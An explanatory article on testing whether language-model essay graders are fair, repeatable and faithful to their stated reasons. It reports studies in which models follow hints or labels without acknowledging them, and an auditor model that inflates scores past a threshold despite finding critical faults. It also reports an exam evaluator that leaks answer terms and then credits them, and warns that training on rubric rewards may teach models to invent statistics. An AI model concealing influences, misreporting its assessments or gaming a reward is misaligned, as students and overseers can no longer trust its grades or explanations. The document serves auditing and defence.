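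These experiments are better evidence about whether an influence shifts scores than about whether models acknowledge it. Popov, for instance, told his models to return only a number, so he could not test whether they would have mentioned the filename.

### Hints in reasoning models

Researchers studied whether models acknowledge what influences their answers to questions before they studied this in grading. According to *The Silent Judge*, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models pushed towards a particular answer wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the push. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. Reasoning models often followed the hint but rarely acknowledged it in their reasoning.

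Later work checks a model's hidden reasoning separately from its visible answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted answer over the correct one. In 11.8% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer. In more than half, the answer did not mention the hint.

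In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its hidden reasoning but in none of its answers. Measured rates of faithfulness can also depend on the method of counting. In the same study, a language model classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a largely keyword-based program classified 82.6% as faithful.

A grader's visible rationale may omit a label that appears in its hidden reasoning. An auditor with access to that reasoning should search both texts and report separately how often the label appears in each. A student who appeals usually sees only the visible rationale, so its lower rate is the one that matters to her.

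### Whether a short justification should mention the label

*The Silent Judge* asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better". A judge that praises the chosen text without mentioning the date has arguably done what the prompt asked, because the date is not one of the text's qualities and a brief explanation can't list everything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* similarly argues that a model may follow a hint but not mention it for lack of space, which makes the explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful.

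The study supports this by sampling several explanations for the same question. The chance of finding at least one acknowledgment rose sharply with the number of samples when the hint was attributed to a professor, but hardly rose when the hint was in metadata. A label above an essay resembles metadata more than a professor's opinion, so the reply may apply less well to grading.

To test it on a grader, an auditor can leave the original prompt unchanged and add a second request after the score and rationale:

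"List everything in the input that affected this score, including information about the student, the date or the source. State whether each item raised or lowered the score. If an item had no effect, do not list it."

The auditor should also include a detail that earlier tests found to have no effect, such as a file number. If the grader leaves out the file number and lists the label mainly for essays whose scores the label changed, it probably left the label out originally for brevity. If it lists the label equally often whether or not the score changed, it is probably repeating what the request suggested. If it still omits the label, brevity does not explain why that grader left it out originally.

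Some omissions are likely, since the models that Hao and colleagues questioned often gave unrelated reasons for their choices. Even if the reply is right, a student who reads a short rationale can't tell whether a label affected her score.

### Influences that nobody thought to vary

These tests can detect only the influences that someone has chosen to vary, so a grader that passes them all may still respond to others. The six kinds of label in *The Judge Who Never Admits* do not include the student's school, the time of submission or a previous mark. Popov notes that names other than those he chose might have had a different effect.

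The effect of a cue also depends on how it reaches the grader. When Popov sent the exam answer to Claude Sonnet 5.5 as text, the label "Claude" raised the mean score from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small trial with uploaded files, the label lowered the mean from 4.77 to 4.49. A school should therefore test labels on its own essays, in the software it uses for marking.

The auditor can start by listing everything the grader receives besides the essay and the rubric, such as the filename, the student's name, teachers' comments and earlier scores. The auditor can then remove anything the grader doesn't need, which is safer than testing each item and hoping the list is complete. For the rest, Tapwal and colleagues suggest five test conditions: no label, a true label, a false label, a placebo, and a label revealed only afterwards.

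Cues inside the essay are harder to test because changing them also changes the text being graded. A student may mention her neighbourhood, use a regional spelling or write in a style that the grader associates with language models. An auditor can vary these cues one at a time, but experienced markers need to confirm that the two versions deserve the same score.

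## Computing the score from the evidence

The tests so far check what influences a finished grader's scores. A developer can instead build the grader so that fewer things can influence the score, usually by splitting the work into two stages. In the first stage, a model reads the text and writes notes with quotations, and the software then locks the notes so that later steps cannot change them. The second stage turns the notes into a score. The three designs in the table differ mainly in what information the second stage can access.

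| Design | What the scoring stage sees | What the design rules out | What can still affect the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only the locked notes | Text, labels and notes | Rewriting the notes to suit the score | The text and labels directly |
| Blind second scorer | Notes and rubric | Any direct effect of the text or labels | Hints in the wording of the notes |
| Fixed rule | Coded findings | Direct effects and hints in the wording | The choice and coding of the findings |

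The designs become stricter from top to bottom, and any gap that remains in a stricter design also remains in the looser ones. With a blind scorer or a fixed rule, the direct effect is zero by construction, because the scoring stage receives the same input if an auditor edits the essay but keeps the same notes. With an instruction alone, the direct effect could be any size, so the auditor has to measure it.

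### Telling the grader to use only its notes

Tapwal and colleagues tested the instruction in a procedure they call Proof-Before-Preference, in which a judge compares two summaries of a document. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, with a quoted passage for every note, and gives no verdict. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only these notes, which it can no longer change. Finally, it adds up the scores and names the better summary or declares a tie.

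In most of the experiments, one language model wrote both summaries of each document, and the summaries differed only superficially. The researchers then varied the labels in five ways.

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | The first summary labelled as a language model's, the second as an older program's |
| Flip | The same labels swapped |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
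| Reveal-After | The swapped labels until the judge has decided, then the "true" ones |

The same model had written both summaries, so even the "true" labels were wrong about one of them. The test is still valid because it only requires the labels to change while the text stays the same.

Five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each judged 1,000 pairs at a temperature of 0. The researchers compared Proof-Before-Preference with a baseline prompt that asked for a verdict and a short explanation, and with another that also listed the four criteria. The table shows how often verdicts changed in the Reveal-After condition, once the judge saw the corrected labels. The last column gives the share of ties under Proof-Before-Preference when there were no labels.

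| Judge | Baseline | Criteria listed | Locked notes | Ties with locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% | 89% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% | 90% |

Listing the criteria made almost no difference, while locking the notes reduced the changes by at least 63 percentage points for every judge. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and did not repeat the experiment with other random seeds. Even so, with 1,000 pairs, sampling error could not explain a gap this large, although it is less certain what the gap means.

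The number of ties complicates this result, because a judge that always declares a tie is unaffected by labels, whether or not it has weighed any evidence. The baseline judges never declared a tie, although their prompt allowed it. Many of the ties were probably right, because two people who each compared the summaries of 100 documents called 94 and 92 of the pairs ties. The option to tie also does not explain the whole result. Judges with the listed criteria declared ties in 71% to 84% of unlabelled pairs, but in only 8% to 22% once the "true" labels appeared. With locked notes, the share of ties hardly changed.

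The baseline figures may also overstate the effect of the labels. Mistral and Zephyr chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs under both the "true" and the swapped labels. Yet when the researchers corrected the labels, Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts and Zephyr changed 82%. These judges may have changed their verdicts because the correction implied that their first answer was wrong. Asking them to reconsider without changing any labels would have tested this.

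The scores did not depend only on notes written before the correction. If they had, no verdict should have changed, but between 5% and 22% did. Gemma had picked a winner in only 77 pairs under the swapped labels. If its 22% covers the same 1,000 pairs, at least 143 of its 220 changed verdicts were ties that became preferences after the correction.

The prompt printed in the paper may explain why. It has an instruction to score from the notes alone, but the document, both summaries and their labels appear below that instruction. If the researchers ran the prompt as printed, the judge could still see all of that material, and only the instruction restricted it to the notes.

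Tapwal and colleagues also report an anchoring ratio, which is easy to misread because it doesn't show how many verdicts changed. It divides the number of verdicts gained by the summary the label favours by the total gained across all outcomes that increased. With locked notes, the "true" labels raised Qwen's choices of the favoured summary from 58 to 68 and its choices of the other from 57 to 60. The ratio is 10/13, or 0.77, even though the labels moved only 1% of verdicts towards the favoured summary. In the baseline, Qwen's choices of the favoured summary rose from 460 to 750, and the ratio is 1. An audit should therefore report the size of the shift next to any ratio of this kind.

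Locking the notes also helped when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The padding moved up to 11% of verdicts towards the longer summary at baseline, up to 14% with the criteria listed, and at most 2% with locked notes. These results come from small models comparing summaries, so they do not show how well locking the notes would work for a larger model marking essays.

### Findings that do not reach the score

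A grader can also write accurate notes and then fail to apply them. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose replacing research papers with structured packages of claims, code, results and failed attempts. A language model audits each package by listing its faults, rating the severity of each, and scoring six qualities from 1 to 5 against written descriptions of the levels.

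To test this auditor, Liu and colleagues planted five faults in each of 23 packages. The auditor found 95 of the 115.

| Planted fault | Found, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| A claim that cites an experiment that does not exist | 23 |
| A claim in favour of an approach that the package records as a dead end | 23 |
| A narrow result restated as a universal one | 23 |
| A main claim with no statement of what would refute it | 21 |
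| An experiment linked to a claim that does not exist | 5 |

The auditor rated the dead-end fault as critical in 22 of the 23 packages. The scoring guide calls for a 1 when the record of failed attempts contradicts the claims, and a 2 when that record is boilerplate. The auditor gave a 3 or a 4 in all 22 cases. In 17 of the 23 packages, it also rounded its overall average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold.

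Liu and colleagues conclude that language models should produce findings and a program should compute the verdict from them. The case is strongest for the overall average, because averaging six numbers takes no judgement. It is weaker for the individual scores, where the auditor might have withheld a 1 because the package had one bad claim but was otherwise sound. The rubric doesn't provide for that, but a person might have been lenient for the same reason. Liu and colleagues did not test the rule they recommend, so the experiment shows that the model departed from its instructions but not that a computed verdict would be better.

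The same pattern appeared in *RealMath-Eval*, where the judge named a student's key error and still gave too many marks. A fixed rule prevents this if the error is on the list. It would not have helped with the last fault in the table, which the auditor missed in 18 of 23 packages. The auditor worked through the claims one by one, so it never reached an experiment that had no real claim. Liu and colleagues suggest checking the links between experiments and claims with a program, which only has to compare two lists.

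### A second model that sees only the notes

A blind scorer receives the notes and the rubric but not the essay. It therefore can't respond to a label printed above the essay, and it can reward smooth prose only where the quotations in the notes reveal it.

The grader's notes can still contain an implicit verdict. Suppose the grader sees the line "Student in top set" above the invented essay and writes that sentence 7 "offers a solid, measured result". Under "Student in bottom set", it quotes the same sentence but writes that it "offers only a single figure". A scorer that never sees either label could then give a 3 to the first set of notes and a 2 to the second.

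An auditor can test for this by collecting pairs of notes that have identical quotations but come from different labels. If the blind scorer's scores differ more often within these pairs than across repeated runs of the same note, the label is affecting the scores through the wording of the reasons. Giving the scorer only the quotations would prevent this, but the scorer would then have to work out why each passage matters.

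Using a blind scorer also has a drawback, because the scorer cannot detect or correct mistakes in the first model's notes, such as an objection quoted as though it were the student's own view.

*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model extracts the components that the rubric requires, and a second model assigns the score. In one example, a science question is scored from 0 to 3. An answer earns a 3 for a valid conclusion and two ways to improve the experiment, a 2 for a conclusion and one improvement or for two improvements without a conclusion, and a 1 for just one of these elements. The first model records whether the conclusion is valid and lists the improvements in a fixed format.

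The second model then receives this record, the question and rubric, and the student's full response. Wang and colleagues want it to check the record against the response and resolve any inconsistencies. But with the full response available, it can also score from a general impression and ignore the record. The extraction makes the grade easier to review but does not ensure that the score depends on the record. An auditor could measure how much seeing the response affects the scores by withholding it from the second model and comparing the results.

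Wang and colleagues tested AutoSCORE on 6,656 short answers and essays with GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. They report that it agreed with human scores better than a single prompt did, especially for complex rubrics and smaller models. In a later comparison in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, AutoSCORE agreed with human raters better than a single overall score did in only 4 of 16 combinations of model and test set. The developers of a competing system ran that comparison, and they didn't apply their calibration step to either method. Still, the results show that extraction before scoring doesn't always improve agreement.

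### A fixed rule

The science rubric hardly needs a second model. Let c be 1 if the conclusion is valid and 0 otherwise, and let n be the number of improvements.

score = c + min(n, 2)

This formula reproduces every level of the rubric. A response with a valid conclusion and one improvement gets 1 + 1 = 2, whatever its style.

Medicine has many scores of this kind. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) separates them into the same two stages, extracting the facts and then applying a rule. Its example is the LACE score, which doctors use to estimate whether a patient will have to return to hospital. A clinician or a model reads the patient's notes and finds a stay of four days (4 points), an emergency admission (3), a score of 2 on an index of other illnesses (2) and two emergency visits (2). Anyone who disputes the total of 11 can look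 up the four facts and check the addition.

A formula already calculates the score in the invented essay's record, but the grader still decides whether "most main claims have specific support". In a stricter version, a program makes that decision. The model lists the essay's main claims and quotes the sentences that give each one specific support, and the program checks the quotations and counts the supported claims.

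| Main claim | Supporting sentences | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Shops will gain trade | 7 | Yes |
| More people will visit | 12 | Yes |
| The air will be cleaner | None | No |

The program gives the first checklist item a 2 if at least one claim has support, the second a 2 if more than half do, and the third a 2 if all do. Otherwise an item gets 0. If two of three claims have support, the items add up to 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, and the score is 1 + 3 × 4/6 = 3. With three main claims, the score is always one more than the number of supported claims.

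The auditor can now calculate what each quotation contributed without running the model again. If the auditor removes sentence 7 from the notes, only one claim has support and the score falls to 2. Removing sentence 12 has the same effect, and removing both lowers the score to 1. If the model had also listed sentence 15, the traders' count of customers, under the first claim, removing sentence 7 would not change the score.

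These calculations apply only to the notes. To find out how the essay would score without sentence 7, the auditor still has to delete it from the essay and run the extraction again.

A rule also has to distinguish a negative finding from a missing one. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) describes this problem in medical scoring, where the standard benchmark treats any fact that a patient's notes do not mention as absent or normal. A patient may be coughing up blood even if the notes do not mention it, and counting the symptom as absent can put the patient in a lower-risk category. The paper recommends checking whether the documented facts settle the category and, if they do not, asking only for facts that could change it.

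A grader can do the same by computing the score for each possible value of an unknown finding. Suppose the student supports her claim about cleaner air with a chart that the grader can't read. The score is 3 if the chart doesn't support the claim and 4 if it does, so someone needs to look at the chart. If the only doubt is whether sentence 15 also supports the claim about trade, the score is 3 either way, so nobody needs to check.

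### What the extraction stage decides

A fixed rule makes the step from findings to score transparent, but the model still selects the findings. If it omits the claim about cleaner air from the list of main claims, the two remaining claims both have support and the rule gives a 4. If it classifies a council survey as too vague to count as specific support, the rule gives a 2. The quotations are genuine and the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

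These choices may reflect an assessment the model has already formed. Huang and colleagues found that small models contained information about an essay's quality before writing any justification. A grader that uses such information could favour evidence that agrees with its initial assessment, and locking the notes afterwards would not remove that bias.

Several precautions limit the problem. The software can withhold labels and student names from the extraction stage, which doesn't need them. It can also leave out the score levels and the formula, so that the prompt doesn't reveal how many supported claims would produce a 3. Another model or a teacher can finalize the list of main claims before the search for support begins, which prevents the extractor from dropping an inconvenient claim.

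To test whether these precautions work, an auditor can rewrite the invented essay in clumsy prose without changing its claims or figures. The extractor should return the same table. If it misses supported claims more often in the clumsy version than in repeated runs on the original, the prose is affecting its output, and the rule then lowers the score for "supports claims with evidence".

### When the notes are wrong

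Notes can also mislead by leaving out how the evidence was obtained. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) built an exam in which students type answers to a language model acting as interviewer. After each message, a hidden second model, the evaluator, reads the conversation, updates a record of which criteria the student has met, and tells the interviewer what to do next. The final grade comes from this record.

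The rubric gives full credit only for knowledge that the student volunteers. For example, a student who describes the setup of the Turing test after a general question meets the criterion, while one who describes it only after the interviewer asks who takes part partly meets it.

Eleven students took the course. The evaluator, which ran on GPT-5.2, graded 40 attempts and gave 20 of them the top grade, E for excellent. After the semester, Challen and Zilles had Claude Fable 5 regrade the complete transcripts with the same rubric, and it gave an E to only 2 attempts. Its grades matched the originals exactly in 35% of cases and were within one level in 80%.

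This comparison changed both the model and the way of grading, so Challen and Zilles repeated the fresh reading with GPT-5.2. The two fresh readings agreed exactly in 65% of cases and came within one level in 39 of 40. Each of them matched the original grades only about a third of the time. The difference therefore came mainly from how the grading worked, not from which model did it. (They do not report how many E grades GPT-5.2 gave on its fresh reading.)

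Challen and Zilles found part of the mechanism using a simulated student that knew all the material but supplied only one fact per question. It deserved at most the second-highest grade, but the live evaluator gave it an E, the highest. To draw out fuller answers, the evaluator had passed terms from the reference answer to the interviewer, which then used them in its questions. The record showed every criterion as met, although the student had needed far too much help for full credit. When the whole transcript was graded afresh, the student received the third of the four grades.

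The evaluator also saw the whole conversation at every turn, so this was not a pure test of scoring from notes. The test also doesn't establish which grades were right. Challen and Zilles each regraded ten attempts without seeing the machine's grades, and agreed exactly on six. One grader was more lenient than both fresh readings, while the other's stricter grades overlapped in range with theirs. The exams carried no marks, and the evaluator influenced the conversation it was grading, which cannot happen with a finished essay.

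Challen and Zilles plan to use a fresh reading of the whole transcript as the official grade, and suggest sending attempts to the instructor when the two grades disagree. Liu and colleagues instead want to compute the verdict from the findings. The two groups were dealing with graders that failed in different ways. The auditor of research packages found a critical fault but did not lower the score enough, so a rule applied to its findings would have helped. The exam evaluator recorded criteria as fully met when they were not, and a rule would have turned those errors into high grades. A school can tell which problem it has by asking teachers to check a sample of notes against the essays. If the notes are accurate but the scores don't follow from them, a fixed rule is a reasonable remedy. If the notes are wrong, the extraction needs fixing first.

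### Qualities that do not fit in a list

Some qualities of an essay are lost when a model reduces it to findings. The table of three claims does not show whether the claims build on each other, whether the student weighs the strongest objection, or whether a reader would find the essay convincing. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* leaves to future work criteria that depend on the whole text or on what it implies.

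A fixed rule is also easy to exploit once students know it. Under the rule for the invented essay, a student could make one claim, attach one statistic to it and receive a 4, while a classmate who made five ambitious claims and supported four would receive a 3. A teacher might reasonably prefer the second essay. The school could add a minimum number of claims or a test of relevance, but each addition gives the extractor another judgement to make.

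These losses matter less for "supports claims with evidence" than for "writes persuasively", which is probably better scored by reading the whole essay. The report to the student should show which scores come from a rule and which from a full reading.

If a criterion falls between these cases, the school can score each essay with both methods and send a teacher any essay whose two scores differ by a point or more. The teacher would see both scores and the claims that the program counted, and could check whether the extractor missed something or the whole reading gave credit for something that isn't in the essay.

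## Sampling, noise and what an audit report may claim

If the invented essay on closing a town centre to cars gets a 3 and a copy without sentences 7 and 12 gets a 2, the drop may be only rerun noise, meaning the variation between gradings of the same text. An audit should therefore start by measuring that noise. The auditor grades perhaps 30 essays five times each, with the settings the school uses for marking, and calculates the standard deviation of each essay's five scores.

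### How much scores change on a rerun

Some models score the same answer differently from run to run even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token and so should in principle repeat itself exactly. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three models regraded 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times each at temperature 0, on a scale from 0 to 10. The standard deviation of the scores for each answer averaged 0.00 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro, which reached 1.16 on one answer.

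Higher temperatures make a judge's scores noisier. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict over 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

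A school can't always set the temperature to 0. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) used OpenAI models to grade 23 students' computational notebooks five times. GPT-4.1, which allows temperature 0, repeated its score exactly for 65% of the students. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, did so for 13%, and its scores for the same student differed by as much as 5 points.

The amount of noise also varies with the task and the scale. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), a model's scores varied by a standard deviation of only 0.3 points when it regraded the same oral examination, compared with 8.8 to 12.6 points between students. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), three models repeated their marks exactly in only 36% to 50% of cases, though the typical variation was about 0.3 marks. In *Iterated creation, grading,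 and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), models scored each project three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same score all three times to 33% of the projects it graded, and GPT-6 Luna did so for none.

An average score can be stable even when individual scores vary. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge scored 9,045 answers from each of three models, scoring each answer five times. The models' averages moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 10% to 14% of the answers did not get the same score every time.

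One way to reduce noise is to grade each text several times and use the mean, as *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) did with ten gradings per response. This does not correct a grader that is consistently too harsh. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Averaging two runs was enough to make a model's scores highly repeatable. Yet on the Portuguese essays, scored out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points.

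A new model version can also invalidate an audit. Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions in five cases, and the scores shifted in all five, by up to 133 points. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays would have detected four of the shifts. A school can regrade such a set after every update and repeat the full audit if the scores move.

### Choosing the essays and fixing the rules

In the invented audit, the school draws 200 essays at random from those that scored 2, 3 or 4, taking the same share of the essays at each score. It leaves out essays that scored 1, because their scores can't fall, and tests a few of them separately by adding evidence. The results of the main audit therefore apply only to essays that scored 2 or more. If the school had taken a larger share of the essays at a rare score, it would have to give each of them less weight in the average.

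The sample also needs enough essays from each group the school wants to report on. Suppose 50 of the 200 essays are by students still learning English, and the effect of removing cited passages has a standard deviation of 1.2 points in both groups. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups is then the estimate plus or minus about 0.38 points. This audit could detect a large difference but would probably miss one of a quarter of a point.

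Before grading anything, the auditor should write down:

- which essays are in the sample, and how many times the grader will score each version
- how a program or person will choose the control sentences and make the edits
- which comparison is the main one, and what result counts as a pass
- when a run may be excluded, for example because the grader returned no score

Without a plan, an auditor can keep making comparisons until one looks significant. A school that compares 20 pairs of groups that do not differ, using the usual 5% threshold, should expect one false alarm. Sunkavalli checked all 66 pairs of models for cases where correcting for harshness would reverse their ranking. He first worked out how large a reversal chance alone could produce across that many pairs, and found none larger.

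A plan also makes it harder to hide a result that does not hold up. Sunkavalli's planned test suggested that the models had a halo effect at least as strong as that of trained human raters. The models' excess over the human raters disappeared in a further check that compared models and people on the same essays and rubric. He reported both results, so readers can see that the question is still open.

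### The invented audit

The 200 essays have six quotations each, for a total of 1,200. The quotation check rejects 12 of them, a failure rate of 1.0%. If the failures were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.6% to 1.7%.

But quotations from one essay are not independent, since a bad transcript, for instance, can spoil all of them. If all 12 failures come from two essays, the audit has found two faulty essays out of 200, and the interval for the rate of faulty essays is about 0.3% to 3.6%.

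The usual way to allow for this is to resample by essay. A program draws 200 essays at random from the sample, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each essay's quotations together, recalculates the failure rate, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. This method works badly when very few essays contain failures. With only two faulty essays, about 13% of the resamples would include neither, so the interval would start at zero. It is then better to count faulty essays and calculate an ordinary interval for their share, as above.

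The same applies to checklist decisions. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had a model make 819 decisions about students' chemistry answers, six to eight per answer. Showing the model five graded examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. Rao and Callison-Burch did not report a standard significance test because it would have treated decisions about the same answer as independent.

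The audit's main test is the necessity effect, compared with matched controls. On average, removing the passages cited in support of a score lowers it by 0.50 points more than removing the controls does. The standard deviation of this difference across essays is 1.2, so the 95% interval is

0.50 ± 1.96 × 1.2/√200 = 0.50 ± 0.17

or 0.33 to 0.67. If the school had decided in advance that the lower end must be above 0.3, the grader passes.

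Adding essays is usually a better way to narrow the interval than repeating gradings. Suppose that rerun noise is 0.5 and that the grader scored each version of 200 essays once. Using 400 essays instead would narrow the interval to ±0.12 and take 800 gradings. Scoring each version of the original 200 four times would narrow it only to ±0.14 and take 1,600.

### Why the average says little about one grade

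The effect of 0.50 is an average over essays that may differ a great deal. The variance of the differences is 1.2², or 1.44. Rerun noise accounts for 2 × 0.5², or 0.50, of this, because each difference compares two gradings. That leaves 0.94, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.97 between essays. If the effects follow roughly a normal distribution, then about 30% of essays have a true effect of zero or less. The cited passages may have done nothing for those students' scores, even though the grader passed the audit. (The real share could be lower, because some of the spread comes from the choice of control sentences.)

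To find out whether the passages mattered in one student's essay, the auditor has to grade that essay many times. The comparison needs two versions, one without the cited passages and one without the controls. The number of gradings of each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (rerun noise / effect)²

where 1.96 sets the 5% significance level and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. With rerun noise of 0.5 and an effect of half a point, n is 15.7, so the auditor needs 16 gradings of each version, or 32 in all. Noise of 0.5 is not unusual. A grader that gives an essay a 3 half the time and a 2 the other half has exactly that much. If the noise were 0.25, about four gradings of each version would be enough, but if it were 1.0, the test would take 63.

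Even 32 gradings show only how the passages affect the grader's average score for this essay, not what happened in the one run that produced the student's grade. Regrading the unedited essay is therefore also worthwhile. If it gets a 3 in nine of 16 runs and a 4 in the other seven, the student's 3 was partly bad luck, whatever evidence the grader cited.

### What each result allows a report to say

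For each test, the table gives a sentence that a report could use and a stronger claim that the test does not support. The figures are invented.

| Test passed | Permitted statement | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation check | "Of 1,200 quotations, 1,188 occur in the essays." | "Evidence supports 99% of the scores." |
| Teachers' review of support | "Teachers accepted 270 of 300 sampled quotations as good reasons for the decision." | "The grader decided for these reasons." |
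| Removal with controls | "Across 200 essays, removing cited passages lowered scores by 0.50 points more than removing similar uncited ones (95% interval 0.33 to 0.67)." | "Every score depends on the passages quoted for it." |
| Cited passages alone | "The cited passages alone scored 0.4 points below the full essays on average." | "Nothing else influenced the scores." |
| Changed notes, same essay | "Replacing a quotation in the grader's notes lowered the score by 0.3 points on average." | "The notes show how the grader reasoned." |
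| Changed label, same essay | "Swapping the 'top set' and 'bottom set' labels changed no more scores than regrading did, within a margin of 3 in 100." | "The grader is unbiased." |
| Score computed by a rule | "Anyone can recalculate the score from the recorded findings." | "The findings are correct." |
| Reruns | "Regrading the same essay gave a standard deviation of 0.5 points." | "The scores are accurate." |
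| Agreement with teachers | "The grader's scores agreed with teachers' scores at a kappa of 0.7." | "The grader relies on the same evidence as teachers." |

The statement about labels needs a margin because a test can miss a real effect. If a label changed 3% of scores, a test on 100 essays would have about a 5% chance of finding no changes. The auditor should set the largest acceptable effect before the test, and report a pass only if the whole interval lies below it.

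Every statement must also include the model version, the rubric version, the date and the kind of essay tested. None of these results supports a claim as broad as "The grader is faithful."

### Benchmarks and training rewards

Benchmark publishers mostly need reliable averages, so noise in individual scores matters less to them than to a student. But noise can still affect the ranking when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its judge's evaluations ten times and found intervals about as wide as the gaps between neighbouring models, so it recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers.

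A publisher should also run the removal test separately for each model in the ranking, because an average can hide differences between models. If removing cited passages lowers one model's scores by 0.6 points and another's by 0.1, the average drop is 0.35, but the judge may be scoring the second model on something else, such as its style.

Choosing the judge that agrees best with a panel of experts can also favor one valid reading of the rubric over another. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, the three examiners split over an omitted provision. Of 26 models, 22 scored in or near the range that two of the examiners had used, and none reproduced the third's stricter reading, although the regulation allowed both readings. A publisher that reports high agreement with experts should say which reading of the rubric its judge follows.

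A developer who uses scores as rewards has a harder problem, because training changes the texts that the grader scores. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model with rubric scores as the reward and tested it at ten points during training. At the best point, its average score on 81 test prompts had risen from 0.756 to 0.795. They caution that they used the same prompts to choose that point and to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate the gain. When a different judge graded fresh responses, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

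The developer therefore needs prompts that were not used in training or selection, and a second grader that did not supply the reward. The developer also has to repeat the removal test on the trained model's output. If including statistics raises the score, the model may learn to invent them. The grader's quotations would still pass the quotation check, because the invented statistics are in the output, and the removal test would also pass, because removing them would lower the score. Only checking the statistics against outside sources would reveal that they were invented.

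### Appeals and the law on grading

A student who appeals needs evidence about her own essay. The school can give her the grading record, the result of the quotation check and the scores from repeated gradings. If a fixed rule produced the score, the school can also calculate what each checklist decision contributed. She also needs a person to reread the essay, though that person's mark will not be a perfect standard either. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal exam answers, cites a German study in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average.

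The law may require a person to be involved anyway. German examination law, which Nagl uses as his main example, requires examiners to read every script themselves and apply the same standards to all of them. They may not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. Candidates are entitled to the essential reasons for their grade but not to a reason for every point, so a quotation for each checklist item goes beyond what the law requires. If a candidate raises substantiated objections, the examiners themselves must reconsider the grade. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, has said that using AI as the only marker breaks current rules.

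The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a score can count as such a decision if someone else relies on it heavily. Nagl concludes that an examiner who simply adopts a model's grade risks breaking this rule. A person affected by a fully automated decision may ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A plausible rationale that misstates what determined the score would arguably not meet that standard.

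According to Nagl, the EU AI Act adds further duties because it classifies systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Providers must document and test these systems, keep logs, and make them accurate and resistant to manipulation. Schools and universities that use such a system must keep its logs, tell candidates that it is in use, and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were postponed to 2 December 2027. A system that only prepares a human evaluation may fall outside the high-risk class, but Nagl thinks this exception is unlikely to cover a system that proposes a grade for an examiner to review.

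Article 86 of the Act lets a student demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision. A school could accurately say that the model generated a provisional score of 3 and a teacher confirmed it. Telling the student that sentences 7 and 12 produced the 3 is a causal claim, which the school should make only after testing it on her essay.

### Seven safeguards for graded exams

Nagl proposes seven safeguards for a grader that works from a rubric.

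1. **A rubric for the task.** The examiner writes or reviews it before grading. It gives credit for arguments, and defensible alternative solutions can earn marks too.
2. **Checked evidence.** The grader quotes a passage for every credit, and a program checks that it exists. A failed quotation counts as a fault in the system and never costs the candidate marks.
3. **Probes before use.** An empty answer must score near zero, padding must not raise a score, and removing a decisive reason must lower it. The examiner fixes the permitted change in advance.
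4. **Repeated runs.** These include different judges and rubric versions, to show how much of the variation comes from each.
5. **Independent human grades.** People grade a sample without seeing the model's scores, and the school compares the model's agreement with them to their agreement with each other.
6. **Escalation.** The grader flags contradictory answers, failed quotations and grades near the pass mark, and the examiner decides every grade.
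7. **Documentation and data protection.** The record includes the model's original proposal and every change that a person made, with the reason.

The probe that removes a decisive reason is close to a necessity test, but the examiner chooses what to remove. A grader could pass it and still cite other passages that had no effect on the score. To find out whether the printed quotations affected the score, a school would have to add a test that removes the quoted passages.

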